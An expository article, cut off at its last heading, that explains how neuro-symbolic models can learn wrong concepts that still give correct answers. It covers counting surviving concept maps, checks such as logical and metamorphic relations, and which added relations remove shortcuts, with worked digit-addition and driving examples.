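# When more relations, transformations and tasks pin down what a model's concepts mean

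## How a model can pass every check with the wrong concepts

Some machine-learning models, called *neuro-symbolic* models, answer a question in two steps. A neural network first picks out named features of the input, called *concepts*, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". A fixed rule then works out the answer from those concepts. Training adjusts the network until the final answers are right. It usually doesn't check the concepts, because someone would have to label them by hand. The network can therefore learn features that lead to the right answers but don't match their names, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*. This is one version of the symbol grounding problem, an old question in cognitive science about what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for.

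*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual example, a self-driving car that takes in a camera image and has to stop or go. Its rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise to go. Suppose the network outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops for pedestrians, so comparing its actions with the right actions will never expose the mistake. Then an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency as long as nobody is on the road. The ambulance could drive into a pedestrian, because the network would report a red light and no pedestrian.

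| What is on the road | What the network outputs | Car: action taken / right action | Ambulance in an emergency: action taken / right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | go / go | go / go |
| Red light | Red light | stop / stop | go / go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | stop / stop | go / **stop** |
| Both | Red light | stop / stop | go / **stop** |

The four rows cover all the possible scenes, so more photographs with stop-or-go answers would not have helped. The error also causes problems beyond the ambulance case. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the car's explanations are wrong too. If a passenger asks why it stopped, it will cite a red light that isn't there. And an engineer who uses a theorem prover to show that the car always stops for pedestrians will have proved something about the network's "pedestrian"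 output, which has nothing to do with pedestrians.

Something similar happens with real photographs. Marconato and colleagues trained a neuro-symbolic model on BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions, using only the correct actions as labels. They scored it by F1, a measure that runs up to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The model got 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. When they also supplied the correct concepts, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. The first model's action score was far from perfect, so some of its concept errors are probably ordinary mistakes. But ordinary mistakes don't explain very well why the version with the better action score had a much worse concept score.

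### Concept maps and the survival condition

Here *g* denotes the true concept values of an input, and *c* denotes the values the network assigns. If the only concepts are the two above, coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent, a photograph that shows someone crossing and no red light has g = (0, 1).

The *concept map* α summarizes what the trained network does by taking each true combination g to the combination c that the network outputs. The intended map is the identity, α(g) = g, and any other map is a *reinterpretation*. The *label function* β takes concept values to the answer. For the car, β(0, 0) is "go" and β is "stop" for the other three combinations. (A label is the right answer that comes with a training example.) The *support* is the set of true combinations that occur in the data.

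A concept map then gives the right answer on all the data exactly when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.

The left side is the answer the model reaches through its own concepts, and the right side is the correct answer. A map that meets this condition and any other checks in force is a *surviving map*. A reasoning shortcut is a surviving map other than the intended one. The 2023 paper used "reasoning shortcut" for the trained network, while the 2026 overview uses it for the map α, which is an advantage because maps can be counted.

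The confused car has α(0, 1) = (1, 0) and α(1, 1) = (1, 0), with the other two combinations unchanged. Since β(1, 0) is "stop", the condition holds in all four cases. This map is a *collapse*, which sends different concept values to the same value and loses the difference between them. A network could also swap the two concepts, with α(0, 1) = (1, 0) and α(1, 0) = (0, 1). That map also satisfies the condition, but it is a *symmetry*, a one-to-one relabelling that loses no information and leaves every verdict unchanged.

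Some wrong concepts do fail the check, but only if the data contain scenes that expose them. Suppose a network cannot detect pedestrians, so that α(0, 1) = (0, 0) and α(1, 1) = (1, 0). It drives on when there is a pedestrian but no red light, so it fails if the data include such a scene. If the photographs all come from junctions where people cross only while the cars have a red light, (0, 1) is missing from the support and the network passes. More varied data would therefore catch this network, but not the one that classifies pedestrians as red lights.

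The intended map is *identifiable* when it is the only surviving map. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a case small enough to do by hand. A network reads pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, one picture at a time, and never reads two different digits as the same one. There are two requirements: its readings of a 0 and a 3 must add up to 3, and so must its readings of a 1 and a 2. That is,

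α(0) + α(3) = 3 and α(1) + α(2) = 3.

The only pairs of digits that sum to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. The network can read the first pair of pictures as either of these, and the digits within each pair can go in either order, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 maps survive, seven of which are shortcuts. Labeling a picture of a 1 fixes α(1) = 1 and hence α(2) = 2, but 0 and 3 can still trade places, so two maps remain. (The paper gives four, which is correct if different digits may share a reading.) A second label, on a picture of a 0, removes the last shortcut and makes the intended map identifiable.

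The example depends on the network reading each picture separately. A network that reads the whole scene at once could treat every combination differently, so α could map combinations that never occur in the data to anything. Marconato and colleagues also count maps that are wrong only on those combinations as shortcuts.

### Four kinds of check

A *check* is any condition that a model's outputs have to meet. In the driving example, the check is whether the model's answers to one task match the right answers. There are four ways to add to this check.

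*Logical relations* connect the answers to different questions. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it has to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, whatever Argentina's real chances are. This example is from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023).

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for what should happen to the output when the input changes in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses such rules to test software whose correct output nobody knows. Suppose a program finds the shortest distance between two places on a large map of two-way roads. It is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists, but a tester can easily swap the start and destination and check that the distance stays the same.

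A *further task*, such as driving the ambulance, is one that uses the same concepts and for which the right answers are available. If the engineers train one network for both vehicles from the start, it can no longer pass while confusing pedestrians with red lights, because the ambulance would get the last two rows of the table wrong. But both vehicles have to stop when a pedestrian is on the road, whatever the light shows, so the network may misreport the light in only those scenes and still pass both tasks.

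A *concept label* gives the correct concept value for one case, as when a person marks a photograph "pedestrian, no red light". This label directly requires α(0, 1) = (0, 1). Labels are so effective because the other three kinds of check constrain the concepts only through their consequences. Marconato and colleagues note that labelling every concept in every possible combination leaves the identity as the only map, but that such dense labelling is often impractical.

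### When nobody can grade the answers

A person could in principle find the confusion about the car in an afternoon by looking through the photographs, but for some questions no person can check the model's answers. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. Anyone can see whether it wins its games, but no human can tell whether its estimate of a single position is off. People do know that turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to who is winning in a position without pawns or castling. When Fluri and colleagues did this, the engine's estimate of the player's winning chances changed by up to 69% in rare cases. They could therefore tell that at least one of the two estimates was wrong without knowing which.

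A violation proves that there is an error somewhere, but finding no violations doesn't prove that there is none, as Fluri and colleagues say of their own method and Chen and colleagues said of automatic output checkers in 1998. Often an error goes unnoticed because the search was too limited, and testing more positions or searching more cleverly for bad ones would have revealed it. But even a complete search would miss a reinterpretation. For example, a forecaster might swap Argentina and Brazil in everything it says. It would still give "Brazil" no higher a chance of winning the cup than of surviving the group stage, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite would still add up to one. Any rule that treats all teams alike holds for the swapped forecasts if it held for the unswapped ones, so asking ten thousand more questions of that sort wouldn't reveal the swap.

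This matters because coherence among the answers is the main evidence left when we can't grade them directly. Using finance questions with an answer key, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found that 60% of the wrong answers from GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were highly consistent across rewordings and similar changes. A stable wrong answer may come from a factual error rather than a reinterpretation, but a check based on agreement misses it either way.

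Mathematicians have a well-organised way to check that a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The checking programs established that the steps follow, but they could not establish that the formal sentence at the end is the Riemann hypothesis rather than some other true statement under that name. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that sentence separately, and two tools then confirmed that it was the one Alpöge had proved. This is feasible for a single sentence, but a network's concepts aren't written out in a form that an expert could read in the same way.

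### What the exact results assume

The survival condition is exact, and the price of that is a set of assumptions about the data and the rule.

The input has to determine the concepts. For example, anyone who sees a photograph must be able to tell whether it shows a pedestrian. This excludes cases such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van, or a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. In these cases a network can do no better than assign some probability to each possible value, so the ideal can't be defined as outputting the true value.

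The second assumption is that the concepts determine the label. It fails at a fork where left and right are both acceptable, because the same concept values go with different answers. Networks output probabilities, so a network can also mix maps, for instance by calling a pedestrian a red light with probability 0.6. For models that reason with probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues proved that under the first two assumptions every best-scoring network is a mixture of surviving maps. Without the second assumption, some or even all of the best-scoring networks may not be such mixtures. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a version of this result for a wider class of models, which requires that a model cannot become more confident in its answer by spreading probability over concept values that lead to different answers. Under these assumptions, if none of the definite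 maps is a shortcut, any network with a perfect score on unlimited data has the intended concepts.

For the intended map to pass the check, the rule has to be correct and the concepts have to cover everything the answer depends on. Suppose the data include a driver who stopped for a fallen tree. There is no pedestrian and no red light, so the intended concepts lead to "go", but the label is "stop". The intended map fails the check, and a network can pass only by calling the tree a pedestrian or a red light. Takemura and colleagues assume throughout that the intended map meets the constraints, and their verification program treats it as an error if the map doesn't.

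The basic results also assume that the network can realise any concept map, which may not be true of real networks. If a map passes every check, this shows only that training could end there. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, therefore distinguishes what the symmetries of a rule permit, what a network's architecture can realise and what training selects.

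## Counting the concept maps that survive

The car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights can go wrong in 26 different ways without ever giving a wrong answer. The collapse and the swap are two of them. A concept map is a finite table, with one entry for each true combination of concept values, so such maps can be counted. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that the number of surviving maps is

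Σ over α in 𝒜 of 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support}.

Here 𝒜 is the set of maps that the network can realise, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The intended map always satisfies the condition, so the sum is at least 1, and the number of shortcuts is the sum minus 1.

Two assumptions turn this sum into a formula. The first is full support, meaning that every combination of concept values occurs in the data. The second is an unrestricted network, one that can send any combination to any other. Now group the combinations by their label, and write C_y for the set of combinations whose label is y. If g has the label y, the map passes on g exactly when α(g) also lies in C_y, and any member of C_y will do. That leaves |C_y| choices for g, where |C_y| is the number of members. The choice for one combination doesn't affect the choice for another, so the |C_y| members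 of the group together allow |C_y| × |C_y| × … × |C_y| possibilities, with one factor per member. Multiplying over all labels gives

number of surviving maps = ∏ over y of |C_y|^|C_y|.

In the driving example, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so the formula gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 surviving maps out of 4⁴ = 256 possible ones. The count grows very fast with the number of combinations per label. A label with four combinations contributes a factor of 256, and a label with ten contributes a factor of ten billion.

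Gaps in the data raise the count further. A combination that never occurs can be mapped to any of the |C| combinations, so it contributes a factor of |C| instead of |C_y|. If the car's photographs never show a pedestrian without a red light, the count rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

Training a second network, a *decoder*, to redraw the input from the concepts can reduce the number of maps. If the first network outputs "red light" for two different scenes, the decoder receives the same concepts for both and cannot redraw both correctly. A *reconstruction penalty* adds these errors to the training loss. Perfect reconstruction requires α to be one-to-one. The first member of C_y then has |C_y| choices, the second has one fewer, and so on, so each factor |C_y|^|C_y| shrinks to |C_y|!. For the car, this leaves 3! × 1! = 6 maps, which exclude the collapses but still include the swap of pedestrians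 and red lights. The result also assumes that the extra style variables a decoder usually receives, for things like handwriting or lighting, cannot carry the missing concept. If they could, the decoder could draw a pedestrian correctly even when the concept was "red light".

### Three-bit parity

Parity, an example from Marconato and colleagues, is a good test case because its symmetries are easy to see. The input shows three bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Four of the eight combinations are even (000, 011, 101, 110) and four are odd (001, 010, 100, 111). Therefore, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps survive without restrictions, and 4! × 4! = 576 survive if maps must be one-to-one.

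Suppose next that each bit has its own network, which sees only that bit. A single bit allows four maps: keep it, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1. Changing any one bit changes the parity, so either constant map would sometimes lead to a wrong label. Each flip reverses the parity, so the number of flips must be even. The networks can flip none of the three bits or any two of them, which leaves 1 + 3 = 4 surviving maps.

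Finally, if one network reads all three bits in turn, it applies the same map to each, so it flips either all of them or none. Flipping all three reverses the parity, so only the intended map survives.

The table compares these numbers with those for a different task on the same bits, where the label is 1 only if all three bits are 1, so the other seven combinations share the label 0.

| Network | Maps it can realise | Survivors: parity | Survivors: "all three are 1" |
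|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the three bits together | 8⁸ = 16,777,216 | 65,536 | 7⁷ = 823,543 |
| Reads them together, one-to-one maps only | 8! = 40,320 | 576 | 7! = 5,040 |
| A separate network for each bit | 4³ = 64 | 4 | 1 |
| One network applied to every bit | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Parity is less ambiguous than "and" with an unrestricted network, but more ambiguous with separate networks, because flips can cancel in a parity but not in an "and". It therefore makes little sense to call a task ambiguous without saying which network is supposed to learn it.

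The architecture matters because the sum in the theorem runs only over 𝒜. A network that receives only one bit cannot make its answer depend on the other two, whatever its weights, so this design rules out most maps before training. It needs no labels, but the engineer must know where each bit is and, for a shared network, that all the bits are drawn in the same way. That is easy with a row of handwritten digits but harder in Kand-Logic, a task about coloured shapes, because the network has to output both the shape and the colour of the same object, and cropping cannot separate them.

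Sharing a network also doesn't always eliminate every shortcut. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give the example of parity with two bits. The unrestricted count is only 2² × 2² = 16, but a shared network can still flip both bits, which leaves their parity unchanged. This shortcut is excluded when there are three bits.

### Digit addition and driving scenes

In the standard test task for neuro-symbolic models, the network sees two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. There are 100 pairs and 19 possible sums. One pair adds up to 0, two pairs add up to 1, and the number keeps rising to ten pairs for a sum of 9, after which it falls back to one pair for 18. Every group size from 1 to 9 thus occurs twice and the size 10 once, so the unrestricted count is

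(1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × 9⁹)² × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸.

Requiring one-to-one maps reduces this to about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹. Reading the digits separately reduces it to 1. If the same network reads each digit separately, a pair of equal digits c must give α(c) + α(c) = 2c, so α(c) = c. Using two different networks, one for the left digit and one for the right, also leaves only the correct reading. The pair 0 and 0 forces both networks to read 0 correctly, and pairing 0 with each other digit then fixes the rest.

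For the BDD-OIA driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues split the 21 concepts into three groups. Nine concern driving forward or stopping. Among their permitted combinations, 280 mean "stop", 7 mean "forward" and 1 means neither. Six more concern turning left, with 7 combinations that allow the turn and 57 that don't, and the last six do the same for turning right. The product is

1¹ × 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ × (7⁷ × 57⁵⁷)² ≈ 10⁹⁰³.

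Even this number is probably far too low for the trained network. The product treats the three groups as if a separate network handled each, but one fully connected network produced all 21 concepts. If such a network can mix the groups, the scenes that mean "stop, no left turn, no right turn" form a single set of 280 × 57 × 57 = 909,720 combinations, and the factor for that set alone has more than five million digits. The formula also assumes full support, but about 16,000 training images cannot cover the more than one million permitted combinations, and a concept map can send each missing combination anywhere.

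### Mixtures of surviving maps

The counts so far leave out networks that mix several maps. Suppose that two maps survive and that a network follows the first with probability λ and the second with probability 1 − λ. In a model that uses probabilistic logic, the probability of a label is the total probability of the concept combinations that lead to it. Each of the two maps always picks a combination with the right label, so the right label gets

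λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 1 = 1,

which is the best possible score. Since λ can be any number between 0 and 1, two surviving maps already imply infinitely many optimal solutions.

Not every network can express every mixture. Many neuro-symbolic models output one probability per concept and treat the concepts as independent. Suppose a scene has a pedestrian and no red light, and the network is trying to represent an equal mixture of "pedestrian only" and "red light only". It has to output 0.5 for each concept. Independence then gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is present, so the car stops with probability 0.75 when it should always stop. Logic Tensor Networks, a type of model based on fuzzy logic, produce the same number because they score "a or b" as a + b − ab, which is 0.75 when both values are 0.5.

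This doesn't make the number of solutions finite again. If the network reports a red light with certainty, it can assign any probability to a pedestrian and the car will still stop. In two-bit parity, the network can't do this for a single image, because any uncertainty about independent bits puts some probability on the wrong label. But it could flip both bits in slanted handwriting and neither in upright handwriting. Every label would be right, and averaged over the images, the network would follow a mixture of the two mappings, in proportions that depend on where it separates slanted from upright.

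Mixtures are useful because a network that spreads its probability over the surviving maps shows which concepts the labels leave undetermined. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) studies how the independence assumption hinders this. The BEARS method works around the problem by training several networks to follow different maps, so that their disagreements show where the concepts are uncertain.

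### Counting by computer

The closed formulas need full support and an unrestricted network, and most practical tasks have neither. When networks read concepts separately, the choices for different combinations depend on each other, so the simple product no longer gives the right count. A program then has to search for the maps.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a program, countrss, as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to shortcuts. The program represents a concept map as a grid of zeros and ones. It then writes a formula in propositional logic that is satisfied only if the map gives the right label for every training example. Each solution of the formula is one surviving map, so a *model counter*, a program that counts the solutions of logical formulas, can count the surviving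 maps. The designers of a task can therefore find out whether it has shortcuts before they train any model.

For three-bit parity, countrss finds 24 maps, and for "all three are 1" it finds 6. Neither number is in the table above, because the program searches a different set of maps. The results fit a set in which each output bit depends on one input bit, as with separate networks, but the three bits may also trade places. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange the bits and 4³ = 64 ways to map their values, giving 384 candidates. Of these, 6 × 4 = 24 survive for parity and 6 × 1 = 6 for the other task. The same set explains what Bortolotti and colleagues found when they kept only one training example. Half of the 384 maps, or 192, get a single parity label right. For the other task, the count was 48 if the example had the label 1 and 336 if it had the label 0. These add up to 384 because every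 map gives the example one label or the other.

For larger tasks, counters can use approximate counting. A common method adds random parity conditions to the formula, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough remain, the program counts them exactly and doubles the result once for every condition it added. This gives a good estimate even when there are far too many solutions to count one by one.

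Takemura and colleagues instead use *answer set programming*, a language in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver finds all the solutions. Their program lets each output of the network stand for any concept, and can also require that no two outputs share one. It forbids every assignment that breaks a relation. For example, if the readings of a 0 and a 3 must add up to 3, it forbids any pair of values with a different sum. The last line forbids the intended map, so any solution the solver finds is a shortcut. If it finds none, the intended map is identifiable.

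They object that countrss lists every possible combination of true concepts, which in the full version of Kand-Logic means 3¹⁸, or about 387 million. Their own program used only two to eight hand-made examples for each task that doesn't involve digits. Leaving out examples can only increase the number of maps that survive, so a count of zero shortcuts would still be zero on the full data, while a large count might shrink. They also stopped the solver at 10,000 maps. Both driving tasks hit that limit within about half a second, which shows that these tasks have many shortcuts but not how many.

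A solver can also catch mistakes in counts made by hand. MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of digit addition whose training pairs contain either two even digits or two odd ones. The even digits have to satisfy

α(0) + α(6) = 6, α(2) + α(8) = 10, α(4) + α(6) = 10 and α(4) + α(8) = 12.

These equations have six solutions. If α(6) = t, then α(0) = 6 − t, α(4) = 10 − t, α(8) = 2 + t and α(2) = 8 − t, and these values all lie from 0 to 9 only if t is from 1 to 6. The odd digits also have six solutions, which gives 36 maps, 35 of them shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues also got 35 shortcuts from their solver. Marconato and colleagues instead counted seven solutions each for the even and odd digits, which makes 49 maps.

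### How hard the general problem is

The solvers are fast on these benchmarks, but any method would probably be slow on some tasks. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether the intended map is the only one-to-one survivor is *coNP-complete*. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here a single shortcut is enough, because the computer can check that it differs from the intended map and satisfies every relation. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because it requires ruling out all the other maps. "Complete" means that every question in coNP can be translated into this one, so a method that always answered it quickly would mean that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

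The proof turns any logical formula into a concept-learning problem. Each variable in the formula gets two network outputs, one for the variable and one for its negation, and two concepts, "true" and "false". The relations restrict each pair of outputs to its own two concepts, either as intended or swapped. Each map they allow therefore corresponds to one assignment of true or false to the variables, and the intended map makes them all true. One further relation allows only the intended map and maps that make the formula true.

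The shortcuts are then the assignments that satisfy the formula, except the one that makes every variable true. That assignment is the intended map, so it would not count as a shortcut even if it satisfied the formula. Takemura and colleagues therefore add a new variable that must be false, which rules out the all-true assignment and keeps the number of satisfying assignments the same. For example, three assignments satisfy the formula "x₁ or x₂", so the learning problem has three shortcuts. The intended map is identifiable exactly when no assignment satisfies the original formula, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

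Because the translation preserves the number of solutions, counting shortcuts is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any formula. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting satisfying assignments is complete for #P, the class of counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. Counting shortcuts is also at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since the count is zero exactly when there are none. An engineer who only wants to know whether a task is safe therefore needs only to use the solver to look for one alternative map.

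### Why a count is not a probability

Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, to train 30 networks on digit addition. Each network read both digits together, and one of the 30 learned the right concepts. If training picked a surviving map at random, each network's chance of doing so would have been about one in 5 × 10⁷⁸. But training starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so it reaches some maps much more easily than others. The formula doesn't account for this, so we can't tell from the count whether a network will learn the right concepts unless the count is 1.

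A count also gives every shortcut the same weight, however much damage it does. Three of the car's 26 shortcuts identify every pedestrian correctly and get only the traffic light wrong, and only when somebody is on the road. An engineer worried about pedestrians could accept those three, but not the other 23.

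## Which added relations remove an alternative

An engineer who finds a harmful shortcut will usually try to rule it out by adding a relation. Any map that satisfies both the old relations and the new one was already allowed under the old relations. Adding a relation therefore never allows more maps, and it removes only the maps that violate it. Takemura and colleagues call this *monotonicity*.

A relation can be true and expensive to collect data for, yet remove nothing because every surviving map already satisfies it. Adding other relations won't make it useful, since they can only remove maps from the surviving set. Marconato and colleagues warn that in some applications there may be no rule that excludes the unintended concepts without also excluding the intended ones.

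### Eight sums and 36 maps

MNIST-EvenOdd, the version of digit addition with 36 surviving maps, shows how much depends on which relation is added. One network reads every digit separately, so a concept map consists of ten readings, α(0) to α(9), each between 0 and 9. The training data contain eight sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12,

1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12.

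Adding the four even sums one at a time shows how many alternatives each removes. With no sums, the network can read the five even digits in 10⁵ = 100,000 ways. Seven pairs of readings add up to 6, so 0 + 6 = 6 cuts this to 7 × 10³ = 7,000. Nine pairs add up to 10, so 2 + 8 = 10 cuts it to 7 × 9 × 10 = 630. With 4 + 6 = 10, the reading of 6 determines the reading of 4, and 6 cannot be read as 0, because 4 would then have to be 10. That leaves 6 × 9 = 54. Finally, with 4 + 8 = 12, the reading of 4 determines the reading of 8, which determines the reading of 2, leaving the six maps counted earlier.

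The reading of 0, called t, determines the readings of the other even digits and runs from 0 to 5. The reading of 1, called s, determines the readings of the other odd digits and runs from 1 to 6. It can't be 0 because 1 + 9 = 10 would then require reading 9 as 10. The table lists all the solutions, which shift the even digits by t and the odd digits by s − 1.

| Shift | Readings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Readings of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
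|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

A shift raises the digits below 5 and lowers the others by the same amount. Each of the eight sums pairs one digit from each group, so the two changes cancel. The even and odd digits don't have to use the same row.

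Most of the 36 maps are collapses. With a shift of 1, for example, the network reads both 4 and 6 as 5. Only two maps give all ten digits different readings. One is the intended map, and the other shifts every digit by 5, which swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on up to 4 with 9. If only the even digits shifted by 5, they would take the readings that the odd digits already have. The solver that Takemura and colleagues used also found exactly one shortcut when the map had to be one-to-one.

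Marconato and colleagues got 49 instead of 36 because they excluded only 0, 1 and 3 from the ten conceivable readings of 8. But the network can read 8 as 3, as the last row shows, and it can't read 8 as 2 or 9. Reading it as 2 would require reading 4 as 10, and reading it as 9 would require reading 0 as −1. Wrongly excluding 3 matters more than its share of the count suggests, because that reading belongs to the one-to-one shortcut, the only shortcut that would still work with a decoder that redraws each digit from the network's reading of it.

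### Adding a ninth sum

The training set has 6,720 examples of these eight sums, and ten times as many would leave the same 36 maps. Adding pictures of a new pair, a 0 and an 8, would also remove none of them, because every one of these maps gives the correct sum, α(0) + α(8) = t + (8 − t) = 8.

A picture of a 4 with a 5 rules out more maps. The network's answer is (4 + t) + (6 − s) = 10 + t − s, which equals 9 only if s = t + 1. The even and odd digits then have to use the same row of the table, which leaves six maps. The one-to-one shortcut is still among them, because it maps 4 to 9 and 5 to 0, which also add up to 9.

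The sum 0 + 1 = 1 removes every shortcut. It requires t + s = 1. Since t is at least 0 and s is at least 1, the only solution is t = 0 and s = 1.

If the order of the digits doesn't matter, there are 55 possible sums, including doubles such as 3 + 3, and 47 of them are not in the data. They fall into four kinds:

| The two digits in the new sum | Example | Number of such sums | Maps left out of 36 |
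|---|---|---|---|
| Both even or both odd, one below 5 and one not | 0 + 8 = 8 | 4 | 36 |
| One even and one odd, one below 5 and one not | 4 + 5 = 9 | 13 | 6 |
| Both even or both odd, both below 5 or both not | 0 + 2 = 2 | 18 | 6 |
| One even and one odd, both below 5 or both not | 0 + 1 = 1 | 12 | 1 |

Which relations the engineer adds therefore matters more than how many. If the engineer added all 17 sums in the first two rows, bringing the total to 25, six maps would still remain. Adding a single sum from the last row leaves only the intended map.

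The sum 0 + 1 = 1 is so effective because no reading can be lower than 0. If the labels gave only the last digit of each sum (2 for 4 + 8), readings could wrap around from 9 to 0, t and s could each take all ten values, and 100 maps would survive the original eight relations. Adding the relation 0 + 1 = 1 would leave ten of them. Even all 55 sums would not rule out the shift by five, because it changes each sum by 10 or not at all and so never changes the last digit.

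The engineer can work backwards from a shortcut. A solver prints one surviving map, such as the shift by five, and the engineer looks for a true relation that this map violates. The sum 0 + 1 = 1 would work, because the map turns it into 5 + 6 = 6, which is false. Each round removes at least one map, so the process must end. Either only the intended map is left, or the solver prints a shortcut that satisfies every relation the engineer can state. Which of these happens depends on what the available relations can define.

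### Swapping two values

You can quickly catch many insufficient sets of relations by swapping two of the intended map's values and checking whether the resulting map survives. If it does, both maps survive and the intended map isn't identifiable. With ten digits there are only 45 swaps to try, compared with 10! = 3,628,800 one-to-one maps. Takemura and colleagues proved the general version, that if the intended map is the only one-to-one survivor, no swap of two values can turn a survivor into another survivor.

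The four-digit example with 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3 fails this test, because exchanging 1 and 2 changes neither sum. In MNIST-Half, a task with the digits 0 to 4, the relations are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Exchanging 2 and 3 keeps the sum 2 + 3 but turns 2 + 4 into 3 + 4 = 7, so this swap breaks a relation, as does every other swap. Here the intended map is also the only one-to-one map that satisfies all four relations. The first two relations fix 0 and 1, which leaves the readings 2, 3 and 4 for the digits 2, 3 and 4. If the network read a 2 as 3, it would have to read a 4 as 3 as well to keep the sum at 6.

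But relations can pass the test and still leave a shortcut. The EvenOdd sums do, because their one-to-one shortcut makes five swaps at once and none of the five survives alone. One might blame the gap between even and odd digits, which no relation bridges. Takemura and colleagues show with a smaller example that bridging such gaps isn't enough. A network reads pictures of 0, 1 and 2, and has to satisfy

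α(1) ≡ α(0) + 1 and α(2) ≡ α(1) + 1 (mod 3),

where "mod 3" means that counting starts again at 0 after 2. Once the network has a reading for 0, the relations determine the other two, so there are three survivors:

(α(0), α(1), α(2)) = (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1).

The last two are rotations of the intended map. The relations link all three digits and rule out every swap. Exchanging 0 and 1, for example, gives (1, 0, 2), and 0 doesn't follow 1. Adding the relation that closes the circle, α(0) ≡ α(2) + 1, would remove neither rotation, because both satisfy it. The same ambiguity arises with a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A network that calls green "amber", amber "red" and red "green" would always be right about which name comes next.

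In MNIST-Half, by contrast, no relation connects 0 and 1 with the other three digits, yet only a single one-to-one map remains. Links between the concepts are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a unique map. Takemura and colleagues suggest that the strength of the relations also matters, since an exact sum constrains the digits more than a sum modulo 3, but they leave open what combination of links and strength would guarantee a unique map.

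Requiring the map to be one-to-one is itself a relation, and often a strong one. In EvenOdd it removes 34 of the 35 shortcuts. In two of the eight benchmark tasks that Takemura and colleagues examined, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math, it removed all the shortcuts. In CLE4EVR, a task about pairs of rendered objects, it left 5,759 shortcuts.

### When no symmetry is left

A swap is only one kind of relabelling, so a stricter test would cover all of them. A symmetry is a relabelling of the values that turns every surviving map into a surviving map. In the modulo-3 example, adding one to every reading is a symmetry because it cycles the three surviving maps.

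Suppose the engineer adds the relation that the network never reads a 0 as a 2. This removes (2, 0, 1) and leaves the intended map (0, 1, 2) and the shortcut (1, 2, 0). Moving every reading up by one still turns the intended map into the shortcut, but it is no longer a symmetry because it turns the shortcut into (2, 0, 1), which the new relation rules out. The only remaining symmetry is the relabelling that changes nothing. The relations now pass the swap test, even though the network can still learn the wrong concepts.

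A relabelling is a symmetry only if it works for every surviving map. A new relation can therefore destroy a symmetry by removing one map, while leaving in place several others that the symmetry linked. Even one extra surviving map prevents uniqueness, so Takemura and colleagues claim only that, without symmetries, no two surviving maps differ by a symmetry. This is true by definition and doesn't limit how many maps survive.

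Collapses, where the network gives different digits the same reading, are another reason why the absence of symmetry is weak evidence that no alternative remains. If collapses are allowed, three maps survive in MNIST-Half. They are the intended map and two that read the digits 0 to 4 as 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 and as 0, 1, 4, 1, 2. A one-to-one relabelling of the readings can't turn the intended map into either of these, because it never makes two different readings equal.

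### One relabelling for everything, or several

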